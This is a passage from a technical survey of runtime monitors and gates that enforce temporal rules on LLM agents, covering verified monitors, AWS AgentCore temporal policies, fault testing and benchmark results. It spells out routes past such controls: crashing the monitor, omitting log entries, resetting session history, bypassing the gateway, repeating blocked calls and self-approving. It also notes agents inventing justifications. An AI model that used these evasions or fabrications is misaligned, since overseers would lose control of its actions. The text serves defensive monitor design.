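If the agent also makes 20,000 allowed requests that need a clearance, the operator blocks 200 of them to prevent ten false permits. Halving the labeller's miss rate would prevent about 50 false permits without blocking anything during downtime, so improving the labeller looks like the better option.

But this assumes that downtime is random. If an attacker can crash the monitor at will, perhaps by having the agent open a document that the labeller can't parse, all 1,000 messages get out under objections only, while mandatory clearance blocks them for as long as the monitor is down. Deliberate crashes are therefore a stronger reason to require clearance than random outages are. The operator can require clearance only for external messages, since the running rule restricts nothing else. An outage then stops those messages, but the agent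 can keep reading and drafting.

Requiring clearances from two monitors means assuming only that at least one of them works, rather than that a particular one does. If each misses 10 percent of violations independently, together they miss 1 percent. But two monitors that share a labeller aren't independent, because a wrong label affects both.

### Evidence the gate can check

The gate can require the monitor to send the facts that justify a clearance, not just the clearance itself. Suppose the approval service signs every approval together with the session number. The monitor sends the gate the signed approval from event 12, and the gate checks the signature with the service's public key. A compromised monitor can't forge an approval because it doesn't have the service's private key.

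The signature settles only half of the running rule, because it proves that somebody approved at event 12 but not that the agent read nothing confidential afterwards. If the agent read the salary list at event 17 and attempts a message as event 21, the monitor can present the genuine approval and leave out the read. Proving that something did not happen requires the complete record, whereas one example is enough to prove that something did.

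The gate therefore needs a log that it knows to be complete and whose alteration it can detect. The usual construction is a hash chain. A cryptographic hash function *H* turns any data into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same code. Each log entry $e_i$ gets a code that depends on all the earlier entries:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, i, e_i)$$

The gate appends every event before it releases the action, and keeps only the latest number and code in its own memory. The monitor can store the log itself. For the message after event 20, the procedure is:

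1. The monitor sends entries 12 to 20 and the code $h_{11}$.
2. The gate recomputes $h_{12}$ to $h_{20}$ and compares the last with the code in its memory.
3. The gate checks that entry 12 is an approval and that entries 13 to 20 contain no confidential read.

Deleting or relabelling event 17 changes its code and every later code, so step 2 fails. An old copy of the log fails too, because it ends too early. If the monitor has lost its copy, it can't supply the entries, so the gate refuses the message.

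The chain preserves labels but doesn't make them correct. If an untrusted classifier wrongly marks event 17 as harmless before the gate records it, the log will preserve that label. The trusted base therefore includes the labeller, along with the approval service, its key, the signature check and the code that writes the log.

For the running rule, this is a lot of work to avoid storing one bit. When nobody has approved anything, the monitor must send the entire session, and the gate must hash all of it for one message. Checkable evidence is more useful when the rule needs a large table, such as approvals for each file and recipient. The monitor can store the table while the gate stores only the root of a hash tree over all the entries. In a table with a million entries, the monitor can prove any entry's value with about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. When an entry changes, the gate uses the same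 20 hashes to compute the new root.

### Keeping the bit inside the gate

The gate can also store *s* and update it at every event, as the monitor would. Histories A and B then leave the gate in different states, so the limiting argument no longer applies. If the monitor crashes, the gate still enforces the running rule.

The parser and compiler that turn the formula into an update table can stay outside the trusted base if something checks the table before deployment. For the running rule there are two states and eight combinations of the labels *read*, *send* and *approve*, which makes 16 rows. The compiler also supplies a claim about what each state means: in "clear" the formula ¬*read* WS *approve* is true, and in "blocked" it is false. A short program then checks three things:

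- The start state is "clear".
- In every row, the next state matches the value of *approve* ∨ (¬*read* ∧ *s*).
- In every row with *send*, the table refuses the action exactly when the next state is "blocked".

If all the checks pass, induction on the number of events shows that the table is correct for traces of any length. Suppose a bug in the compiler makes the table stay in "clear" after a read. The expected value is false ∨ (false ∧ true), which is false, so the checker rejects that row. A rule with ten temporal operators and eight labels could need 1,024 × 256 = 262,144 rows, which a program can easily check even though a person couldn't read them all. The checker becomes part of the trusted base, and somebody still has to confirm that the formula expresses the intended rule.

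The labels also have to come from trusted code, which is difficult if deciding whether a file is confidential requires a language model. One solution is to make the labels deliberately too broad. The trusted labeller can mark every file access outside a public folder as *read*, mark every outbound connection as *send*, and accept *approve* only from the approval service. Extra reads and missing approvals can turn *s* from true to false, but never from false to true. So whenever *s* is true with the broad labels, it is also true with the exact ones, and the gate never releases a message that the exact rule forbids.

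The drawback is more requests for approval after harmless reads. An untrusted classifier can't safely remove these requests, because labeling a file harmless would then clear it. The classifier can still add restrictions, for example when somebody has left a salary list in the public folder.

### Small checkers for untrusted proofs

Checking an untrusted tool's output has precedents in systems that run other people's code. *Provably Correct Runtime Monitoring* (Aktug, Dam and Gurov, 2008) studies tools that write a monitor's code directly into a Java program. The modified program carries annotations that describe how the embedded monitor's state changes, and the device that receives the program can verify these annotations efficiently. The device has to trust the verifier but not the tool that inserted the monitor.

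The verifier itself can be wrong, and *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports this problem in the Linux kernel. Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel after a built-in verifier has checked that they are safe. The verifier rejects some safe programs because it tracks the range of each number separately. One such program writes *u* bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then at most 800 − *u* bytes directly after them. The data always fits, but the verifier records only that both lengths lie between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the second write might reach byte 1,600.

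An external solver can prove that this can't happen, here in 33 steps, and a checker in the kernel verifies the proof, so nobody has to trust the solver. But the existing checker, about 5,000 lines of C, had 13 previously unknown bugs. For some steps, it accepted the supplied conclusion without verifying it. Cai and colleagues showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs past the safety check.

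They replaced it with Keel, a checker they wrote and verified in Lean. They proved that Keel accepts a proof only if the unsafe case is impossible, that it handles memory safely, and that its running time and memory use grow at most linearly with the input. A gate would need the linear bound too, or a compromised monitor could stall it with an enormous proof. On 1,891 recorded proofs, Keel accepted every proof the old checker did and 16 more valid ones, and it ran 1.3 times as fast inside the kernel.

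Keel doesn't check that the analyser submits the right condition for proof, so the analyser remains in the trusted base, along with the C compiler and some other components. The table checker for the running rule has the same limit, because it doesn't check the formula or the meaning of the labels.

### Verified monitors

A designer can also leave the whole monitor in the trusted base and provide better reasons to trust it. This would add little for the one-bit update rule, but it makes more sense for an engine such as MonPoly, whose tables and time windows are much harder to get right. VeriMon evaluates the same kind of rule as MonPoly. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2019), Joshua Schneider and colleagues proved VeriMon's algorithm correct in the proof assistant Isabelle and generated the program from the verified definitions. They compared its verdicts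 with those of two unverified monitors and found discrepancies.

A theorem of this kind assumes that the monitor's input is complete and correct. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) consider an agent that tests a client's websites for weaknesses. Its contract limits it to certain hosts, to the HTTP methods GET and HEAD, and to 10,000 requests. They proved, with core theorems checked in Lean, that every sequence of effects the monitor releases satisfies the contract, whatever the agent attempts. The theorem assumes that nobody has compromised the monitor, that the monitor receives every effect before it happens, and that each event it receives describes the effect correctly. A monitor in the operating system kernel wouldn't meet the last condition here, because encryption hides whether a request is a GET or a POST. David and colleagues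 therefore require the check to happen where the method is still visible, such as in a wrapper around the tool.

**What Tether proves.** Tether, by Sistla and colleagues, is the most complete verified monitor for agents so far, and it shows where the proofs stop. Its policy engine keeps a label *T* for everything the agent has seen, the agent's current privilege level, and a label σ(*r*) for every file or network address *r*. The confidentiality labels run from public through internal and sensitive to secret, and ⊔ combines two labels by taking the more restrictive. A second scale records whether data is trustworthy. The main updates are:

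| Action | Update |
|---|---|
| The agent reads *r* | *T* := *T* ⊔ σ(*r*) |
| The agent writes to *r* | σ(*r*) := σ(*r*) ⊔ *T* |
| A command copies *r* to *d* | σ(*d*) := σ(*r*) ⊔ the label of *d*'s folder |

Copying doesn't raise *T*, because the contents never reach the language model. None of Tether's actions lowers *T*, so a confidential read affects the rest of the session. Sistla and colleagues left out an action for releasing data because their policy didn't need one, and say it would be easy to add. To enforce the running rule, Tether would need such an action for approvals, and proofs about a policy would have to cover it.

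Some of the Lean theorems hold for every policy. They show that adding a rule that allows an action can't cancel another rule's denial. If one policy requires another, nothing in the first can override a denial by the second. The order of the rules makes no difference. These results rule out several common errors in long policies, but they don't show that any particular policy is adequate.

Sistla and colleagues therefore also proved seven statements about the 24-rule policy from their experiments. One is that secret data never reaches an outside host, however many actions the agent takes. This statement is about where the data flows, not how it is labeled, so its proof also covers the label updates. A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them, so the model isn't in the trusted computing base.

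Tether's theorems are all about abstract actions such as "read" and "copy". A component called Isolate infers those actions from the system calls that a shell command makes, and Isolate has not been proved correct. If a script reads one file and later writes another, Isolate conservatively assumes that data flowed between them. But if it misses a way of copying data, the policy engine will correctly apply the policy to an incorrect set of actions.

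Sistla and colleagues tested Isolate by generating random data flows, carrying them out with different mechanisms, such as pipes and symbolic links, and comparing its labels and verdicts with the correct ones. They also had a language model attack the complete system in ten tasks. The attacks' success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed gaps such as the handling of hard links, which give one file several names. The fixes are good evidence that the testing was useful, but one model's failure in ten tasks doesn't prove that no gaps remain.

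The main evaluation compared Tether with Auto Mode, the Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews commands, by replaying recorded runs of coding agents.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy as text | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

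The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether can trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues judge that 28.2 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other require assessing content, which no monitor of this kind can do. For example, an agent might make a malicious edit to a file it is allowed to change. Other runs involved databases or background processes. Tether can't trace their effects and can only block them outright.

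The policy was also refined by testing it on benchmark traces, so it could do worse on unfamiliar attacks. Of the 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands such as one that searches every file on the computer, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents.

To guarantee a temporal rule, a gate has to refuse any command whose analysis times out. Otherwise, an attacker will look for commands that take too long to analyse. The evaluation counted a run as released if Isolate timed out, but this barely affected the figures because Tether had already blocked the only attack that timed out.

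### The designs compared

The table shows what happens to an external message that the running rule forbids, assuming that the labels are correct and the gate works.

| Design | Monitor crashes | Monitor is late | Monitor loses its state | Monitor sends false output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections only | released | released | released if it forgot the read | released |
| Mandatory clearance | refused | refused | released if it forgot the read | released |
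| Evidence from a complete log | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| Bit inside the gate | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| Verified monitor with mandatory clearance | refused | refused | refused if the proof covers restarts | refused if the fault is one the proof excludes, released if an attacker controls the monitor |

All five designs can release the message if the labels are wrong. For the running rule, the bit inside the gate is the best choice because it gives the same protection as a complete log with much less trusted code. It also causes no false refusals when the monitor is down. An untrusted monitor can still add objections under more complicated rules.

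### AWS's temporal policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product that keeps the history of an agent's actions in the service that enforces the rules. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks them against policies stored outside the agent's code. Rules in Cedar, the original policy language, depend only on the current request. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Dogwood's rules can also depend on earlier actions.

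According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the policy engine records each session's events and evaluates the rules on every request. Rules can require an earlier event, require that a condition has held since some event, or count and add up events within a time window. The engine refuses anything that no rule permits, and a prohibition overrides a permission. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, adds that agents never access the stored history.

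This protects the history from the agent, but the engine is still in the customer's trusted computing base for the temporal rule. If the engine loses an event or evaluates a rule wrongly, nothing else checks its decision. The protection covers only traffic through AWS's gateway, so a script with its own network connection can bypass it. Sistla and colleagues add that a monitor that records events but doesn't label files misses data flows that the harness doesn't log.

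A condition can look back at most 24 hours, but a session can last longer if the caller never leaves it idle for 24 hours. A rule that forbids messages after a confidential read "within the last 24 hours" therefore stops blocking them once the read is more than 24 hours old, even if the session is still open. It is safer for the running rule to permit a message only if somebody has approved within the last 24 hours and the agent has read nothing confidential since the approval. An agent that has read nothing confidential then needs approval too, but a confidential read blocks messages until somebody approves again, however long ago the read happened.

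A condition about a completed action matches only after the tool has responded. AWS advises callers to wait for a response before making a request that depends on it. An agent controlled by an attacker can ignore this advice, so a rule that matches only completed reads could miss a read that is still in progress.

The history also depends on a session number that the caller chooses. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that the gateway ties this number to the caller's authenticated identity. When a request passes through AWS's own agent runtime, a signed token carries the number to later steps, so components along the way can't alter it. But each new session starts with an empty history, so an agent that can pick the number can read the salary list in one session and send the message in another. The application has to choose the number instead, and it should start a new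 session only when it also clears the agent's conversation and notes.

AWS documents what happens in several kinds of failure:

| Situation | Documented behaviour | Effect on the running rule |
|---|---|---|
| A request has no session number | The request fails | No message goes out |
| An operator adds or changes a temporal policy | Open sessions end with an error, and a new session starts with an empty history | The record of earlier confidential reads is gone |
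| The session is idle for 24 hours | The session expires | The record may be gone when the agent resumes the conversation |
| The gateway doesn't authenticate callers | Callers that use the same session number share one history, and AWS calls the policy "advisory only" | One caller's approval can cover another caller's read |
| The gateway lacks permission to obtain identity tokens | Temporal enforcement "fails" | Unclear, because AWS doesn't specify whether requests still go through |

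The policy change is the most deceptive of these because the service first refuses the request, which looks safe. The documented remedy is to start a new session, which has an empty history, and send the request again. If the agent's conversation still contains the salary list, the retry is a false permit under the temporal rule. The safer form of the rule requires an approval in the history, so it refuses the retry.

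Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes a newer service, available as a preview, that helps companies write such policies. A language model drafts rules from company documents and logs, and automated reasoning checks them for conflicts and unintended access. Before accepting a change, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Greenlight deploys the approved rules to the AgentCore gateway or Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. It can reduce mistakes in the rules, but the gateway or sandbox still has to enforce them, so Greenlight doesn't make a gateway failure any less serious.

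AWS's two guides to temporal policies don't specify what the gateway does if the policy engine or its stored history is unavailable. Jinno (2025), in *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, reports that during the December 2025 preview, before temporal policies existed, a request to list the tools failed with an internal server error because policy evaluation failed. One developer's experience with one kind of request can't establish that the current service always refuses requests when evaluation fails. A customer who depends on this behavior should ask AWS for a written commitment, and can also test it by removing the gateway's token permission in a test account and attempting a message that the rule forbids.

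## Testing a monitor and reading the published results

Tests of a monitor should begin with its logic. If the monitor gives wrong verdicts in normal operation, a wrong verdict during a crash test is hard to interpret.

### Comparing verdicts on every short trace

The first test extends the earlier short-trace check from the formula to the monitor itself. It compares the monitor with an evaluator, a second program that searches backwards from each external message for a read or an approval. Someone who hasn't seen the monitor's code should write the evaluator. The evaluator stores nothing between events, so it can't share a bug in how the monitor updates *s*.

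The test compares the two verdicts after each event. An event can have any combination of the labels *read*, *send* and *approve*, including none, which makes eight possibilities per event and 8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096 = 4,680 traces of one to four events.

If a monitor has *m* states and the correct rule needs *n*, a wrong monitor will give a wrong verdict on some trace of at most *m* + *n* − 1 events. To see why, we group together those of the *m* + *n* states that give the same verdicts on every sequence of *k* events. Increasing *k* by one either splits a group or changes nothing, and once a step changes nothing, no later step will. There can't be more than *m* + *n* groups, so the splitting has stopped by *k* = *m* + *n* − 1. If the monitor is wrong, its starting state and the rule's are in different groups by then. For the running rule, *m* and *n* are both 2, so traces of up to three events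 are enough.

This holds only if the monitor has no more states than its designer thinks. For example, a list that fills up after 10,000 files adds a state that short traces don't reach, so the tester should also run random traces with many thousands of events.

A high rate of agreement on long traces can be misleading. *AgentLTL* includes a rule that every file name or identifier in an agent's answer must have appeared in a tool's output. A language model that judged the same answers agreed with the rule's verdict 77.6 percent of the time. But the rule passed 20.9 percent of answers and the model passed 6.4 percent, so their verdicts would have agreed 75.4 percent of the time even if they were unrelated. A tester should therefore count wrong permits and wrong refusals separately. Both counts should be zero for a monitor that follows a fixed formula.

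### Testing windows at their limits

The earlier rule with two windows, an approval within 6 steps and a checkpoint within 3, needs 40 states. By the same argument, full certainty could take traces of 79 events, and there are far too many of those to try. The tester has to choose traces near each limit instead. For the approval window alone, these would be useful:

| Trace | Age of the latest approval | Expected verdict |
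|---|---|---|
| *approve*, 4 lookups, *send* | 5 steps | allowed |
| *approve*, 5 lookups, *send* | 6 steps | allowed |
| *approve*, 6 lookups, *send* | 7 steps | refused |
| *approve*, 6 lookups, *approve*, *send* | 1 step | allowed |
| *approve*, 258 lookups, *send* | 259 steps | refused |

The last trace catches an eight-bit counter that wraps round to 0 after 255, because such a counter would show an age of 3.

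For a ten-minute limit, the tester should try approval ages of 599,999, 600,000 and 600,001 milliseconds. Under Gunadi and Tiu's update rule, an approval has expired at exactly 600,000, so an evaluator that counts exactly ten minutes as "within ten minutes" will give a different result at that value. Somebody then has to decide which reading the operator wants. Other useful cases are two events with the same timestamp and a clock that jumps back an hour.

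### Injecting faults

A monitor with correct logic can still fail to stop a message if an event never reaches it. Fault tests run the complete system with harmless test tools and break one thing at a time. A script should replace the agent so that every run makes the same requests.

The tester also needs a ledger of the agent's effects that neither the gate nor the monitor writes. A test mail server can list the messages it received, a test file server can list the files it delivered, and the approval service supplies its own records. After each run, the independent evaluator checks this ledger. The monitor's log can't replace it, because if the monitor missed a read, its log will also omit that read and the run will look compliant.

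The ledger can also help find the cause of an error. Xiao and colleagues use one checker to gate calls and to score recorded traces. They prove that for a safety property, as long as the rule's assumptions about the environment hold, the checker rejects a complete trace exactly when it rejects some beginning of it. A tester can therefore replay the ledger through a fresh copy of the monitor. If the copy finds a violation that the live monitor missed, the fault lies in the events, the timing or the stored state, since the logic is identical. Replaying can't reveal a mistake in the formula, because both monitors use the same one.

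For each fault, the script should attempt a message that every rule allows, a message that only the running rule forbids, and a message that the gate's own policy forbids. The gate must refuse the last of these in every test, whatever the design. For messages that its policy permits, this is what should happen:

| Fault | Objections only | Mandatory clearance |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor crashes before it answers | The gate releases the message at the deadline and alerts the operator | The gate refuses |
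| The answer comes too late | The gate releases the message at the deadline and logs the late objection | The gate refuses and ignores the late clearance |
| An event is missing or out of order | The monitor notices the gap in the numbering and objects until it has caught up | The monitor gives no clearance until it has caught up |
| An event arrives twice | The monitor ignores the second copy | The monitor ignores the second copy |
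| The monitor loses its state | It restarts with *s* false and objects until it has replayed the log or somebody approves | It gives no clearance until it has replayed the log or somebody approves |
| The monitor sends a false objection | The gate refuses, even if every rule allows the message | The gate refuses, even if every rule allows the message |
| The monitor falsely reports no violation | The gate releases the message, even if the running rule forbids it | The gate releases the message, even if the running rule forbids it |

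Some of these results are false permits under the temporal rule. The tester should record them as known limits of the design rather than report them as bugs.

The effect of a dropped or repeated event depends on which event it is. Dropping a read causes a false permit, while dropping an approval causes only a false refusal. Suppose the true order is *approve*, *read*. If a second copy of the approval arrives after the read, a monitor can wrongly set *s* to true and let the next message out. The same can happen if the two events arrive in reverse order. The timing of a crash also matters, so the tester should stop the monitor before and after each step, for example after it updates *s* but before it saves the new value.

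To test whether the monitor is outside the trusted computing base for the gate's policy, the tester should replace it with a hostile program. This program can clear every request, send random bytes or enormous messages, replay yesterday's signed answers, object to revocations and try to open the gate's database. Meanwhile, the script makes thousands of requests that the gate's policy forbids. If any of these requests appears in the ledger, the monitor is not outside the trusted computing base for that policy. The earlier proof covers the gate's decision rule, and this test covers the code around it, such as the parser for the monitor's messages.

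### Choosing what to count

Four measures describe most of what an operator needs to know:

| Measure | What to count | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Violations released | Forbidden actions that took effect | Forbidden actions the agent attempted |
| False refusals | Allowed actions the gate refused | Allowed actions the agent attempted |
| Task completion | Tasks the agent finished without a violation | Tasks that can be finished without a violation |
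| Delay | Added waiting time | Checked calls, and separately tasks |

The first measure needs two figures, one for the gate's policy and one for the temporal rule.

Repeated attempts distort these rates. Suppose one agent's forbidden message gets out on the first attempt, while another agent's message is refused 50 times. The release rate is 1 in 51, or 2 percent, although half the agents that tried to break the rule succeeded. The share of tasks with a release is therefore also useful to report. For delay, the slowest calls matter more than the mean. If 99 calls wait 1 millisecond and one waits 2 seconds, the mean is 21 milliseconds, although no call waited close to that long.

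A report of "zero violations" can mean very different things:

| Test | Forbidden attempts | Released | What the zero supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never tries anything forbidden | 0 | 0 | Nothing about the monitor |
| A few attacks, with rules fixed beforehand | 17 | 0 | A release rate below about 16% |
| Many attacks, with rules fixed beforehand | 1,000 | 0 | A release rate below about 0.3% |
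| Many attacks, with rules revised until they caught all of them | 1,000 | 0 | That the rules cover these 1,000 attacks |

The percentages are the highest release rates *p* at which *n* independent attempts would still produce no release 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Running the same 17 attacks three times doesn't give 51 independent attempts, because a gap in the rules would affect the same attack each time. In the last row, the rules might be a list of the 1,000 addresses that the attackers used. They would catch every attack in the test but miss any that used a new address.

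### Results for agents under enforcement

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives the most detailed published figures for blocking calls before they run. Its system, Agent-C, runs a solver check while the model is writing a call. If the call fails the check, Agent-C deletes it and has the model write another, up to a fixed number of attempts. This requires the model's next-token probabilities. For commercial models that don't provide them, Agent-C discards the call and sends the whole prompt again.

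The researchers took 115 retail customer service tasks and 50 airline booking tasks from τ-bench. They added 17 adversarial tasks in each setting, in which a user asks for something the rules forbid, such as the details of another customer's order. They compared Agent-C with an unrestricted agent and two existing guardrails. AgentSpec applies hand-written rules to actions, and DynaGuard uses a language model to check whether each call follows the written policy.

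| Agent and guardrail | Ordinary retail tasks without a violation | Ordinary retail tasks completed without a violation | Adversarial retail tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, unrestricted | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unrestricted | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
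| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5, unrestricted | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

A working enforcer should score 100 percent when the evaluation measures compliance with the rules it enforces. The 100 percent figures are therefore good evidence that the program works, but little evidence that the rules match the written policy. The harm figures are more independent, because the researchers listed the malicious actions for each task by hand, but there were only 17 such tasks per setting. Some of the baseline figures seem to come from even fewer tasks, since one harm rate is 14.29 percent, or one in seven, which is impossible with 17 tasks.

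The completion rate also rose partly because the study counts a task as failed if the unrestricted agent broke a rule while finishing it. Claude broke a rule in 7 percent of the ordinary retail tasks, and Agent-C raised its completion rate by 3.9 points, so the whole gain could come from tasks that Claude had previously finished by breaking a rule. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed slightly more with AgentSpec (38.7 percent) than with Agent-C (35.8 percent). None of the study's measures separates false refusals from other causes of failure.

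With Qwen3-32B, the average ordinary task took 480 seconds under Agent-C, compared with 333 for the unrestricted agent, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. An operator might accept Agent-C taking 44 percent longer than the unrestricted agent for refunds, but the extra time includes rewriting rejected calls and longer conversations, so it doesn't show how long a single check takes.

Approvals are the weakest part of the set-up. Some τ-bench rules require the customer's explicit confirmation, so the researchers gave the agent a tool, *action_confirmed*, which records the customer's approval in the trace. If the model calls this tool without asking the customer, the run still counts as compliant with the rule. For the rule in the running example, the same design would let the agent approve its own message.

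**Rules taken from the correct solution.** *AgentLTL* measures how well agents follow a set procedure, using artificial arithmetic tools with names such as *tool_a*. For each task, a program carries out the procedure correctly, and other code turns this solution into rules about branches, arguments, order and the number of calls. The same rules then both restrict the agent and score it. The score is a weighted share of the rules that the run satisfied:

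$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of violated rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}$$

The study compares unrestricted agents with two kinds of enforcement. "Block and warn" stops a call that breaks a rule and sends the agent the reason. "Soft block" does the same but ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Unrestricted | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
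| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

The average score across the seven models rises from 0.76 to 0.85 with "block and warn" and falls to 0.75 with "soft block". Ending a run early leaves required calls undone, which also count as violations. "Soft block" is the worst setting for four models according to the paper's text, but for three according to its table.

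A run can score high even if a forbidden action got through. In one example task, the rules have a total weight of 46.5, and a rule about the overall order has a weight of 4. A run that breaks only this rule scores 1 − 4/46.5, or about 0.91. If the rule were "no external message without approval", a leak would lower the score by only about 9 percent. "Block and warn" also lets the agent override a block by repeating the blocked call exactly in its next call. The study found that agents rarely did this, but an attacker who controlled the agent would do it every time.

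The rules also come from the correct solution, so they contain information that no operator has in advance. A warning that a call is out of order gives the agent a hint about the answer. The gains therefore show how agents respond to good corrections. A company's general rules would probably help less.

In the unrestricted runs, correct answers were a poor guide to compliance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94 percent of the time but satisfied the rule about overall order in only 15 percent of checks. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedures better, scoring 0.874, but was right only 43 percent of the time. Many of the order violations were probably harmless because the tools only do arithmetic, but similar violations would matter more with tools that send payments or messages.

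*AgentLTL* also uses the score as a training reward. After this training, a small model, Qwen3-4B, went from 13.4 to 57.2 percent correct answers on the full benchmark. Its compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its calls per task fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Training of this kind should reduce forbidden attempts, but a gate is still needed for those that remain.

**Guiding the agent.** An agent that only receives refusals may keep trying the same call. MENTOR, by Anand and colleagues, therefore also suggests calls that bring the task closer to completion. It finds them by treating the task as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. In each position, it marks calls that break a rule at once, calls that make a later violation unavoidable, and calls that help to fulfil an open duty.

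Suppose an agent must answer a customer before it finishes, and may never write to outsiders after reading a confidential file. Reading the file breaks neither rule, so a monitor that checks each rule separately would allow it. But the agent could then never answer the customer, so the game marks the read as unsafe. MENTOR can give its advice as text in a tool's output. If it can access the model's probabilities, it can also prevent the model from writing an unsafe call and make helpful calls more likely.

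Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on three benchmarks covering eight domains, with both commercial and open-weight models. They report that agents complied clearly better with MENTOR than with other guardrails or no shield, and that small open-weight models with MENTOR complied better than commercial models without it. They also found that the evaluator of one benchmark, SOP-Bench, accepts some incorrect runs because it doesn't check the relevant arguments. An agent could get credit for calling the right tools in the right order with the wrong customer's number.

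The weak point is the language model that labels events. In the travel example, business class requires an urgent reason, and agents often invented one. MENTOR's formula handles this correctly only if the labeller distinguishes a reason the traveller gave from one the agent made up.

### Results for detecting violations

VIGIL, by Li and colleagues, checks runs that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that companies publish for agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drafts formal rules from each skill's documentation, and a solver then checks the recorded events against those rules.

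On 152 labelled runs from two benchmarks, VIGIL found 95.8 percent of the violations, and 89.6 percent of its alarms were correct. If each run counts once, the only counts that fit these percentages are 69 of 72 violating runs caught and 8 of 80 compliant runs flagged. The false-alarm rate would then be exactly 10 percent, slightly worse than the "below 10%" in the abstract. The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was about 92.6, or 15.8 points above the best baseline.

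Nearly half of these runs contained a violation. If only one in a hundred did, about 9 percent of VIGIL's alarms would be correct. VIGIL flagged 10 percent of compliant runs, and an operator who wants to use it as a gate should look at that rate instead of the share of alarms that were correct.

Li and colleagues also ran skills from NVIDIA, Databricks and other organisations, and confirmed violations in 34 of 216 runs. One violation came from a defect in how NVIDIA's skills work together, which NVIDIA acknowledged. The researchers replaced the external command-line tools with programs that only logged calls. The verdicts could stop the replay of a trace but not a live action, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would recover after a refusal.

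VIGIL's rules can use only terms that occur in the run, so rules that require an earlier event need careful testing. Suppose a rule requires approval before an agent that has read a confidential file can send a message. If the agent reads the file and sends a message with no approval anywhere in the run, the approval term matches nothing and the rule should fail, as intended. But VIGIL also reports clauses it can't connect to the run as "unsupported". If it treated the approval clause this way, it would drop the rule and miss the violation.

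**Temporal monitors and language-model judges.** Alamdari and colleagues compared their monitor TRAC, which uses formula progression to find violations, with language-model judges that read the whole log. Agents delivered packages in a planning problem, cooked in a text game and carried out simulated science experiments. The judges read the rules in English, with or without examples. One group of judges also received perfect labels for every step, so any remaining mistakes came from reasoning about the rules rather than recognising events. TRAC used labels from a language model.

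Small labelling models with TRAC matched or beat frontier judges (see the section on labelling), but the reference answers came from TRAC's own monitor with perfect labels. If that monitor misjudges a formula, its wrong answer counts as correct and a judge that gets it right loses points. The judges also had to interpret English sentences, while TRAC received formulas, so some disagreements may be about what a sentence means. An independent evaluator for the reference answers would remove the first problem, and checking a sample by hand would give some idea of the second.

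Alamdari and colleagues also extended TRAC to predict violations. Before the agent acts, the system samples *n* possible next outputs and calculates the share that would break a rule. If the share exceeds a threshold, the system can add a reminder to the prompt, draw new outputs until one is acceptable, or switch to a safer model. They report that this significantly reduced violations and largely preserved task performance.

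As with simulated runs, a few samples can all look safe by chance, so prediction can't replace checking the actual call. Prediction is more useful for steering the agent away from refusals.

### Which results are comparable

In all five systems, somebody has to trust the monitor for the temporal rule to hold. They differ in who writes the rules and who labels the events:

| System | Who wrote the rules | Who labels events | What has to work for the temporal rule |
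|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | The researchers, from τ-bench's policies | Ordinary code, using calls, results and queries to the tools' data | The solver, the translation into logic and the queries |
| TRAC | The planning benchmark for one environment, the researchers for the other two | A language model | The labeller and the progression code |
| VIGIL | A language model, from the skill's documentation | Ordinary code | The event collector, the labelling code and the solver |
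| MENTOR | Language models, from a manual | A language model | The labeller, the game and the solver |
| AgentLTL | A program, from the correct solution of each task | Ordinary code, using calls and results | The recorded trace and the checker |

Comparisons within one study are the most reliable because the tasks and models are the same. Agent-C can be compared with AgentSpec on retail tasks, although Agent-C's developers also wrote the AgentSpec rules. The three settings in *AgentLTL* can be compared because they use identical rules.

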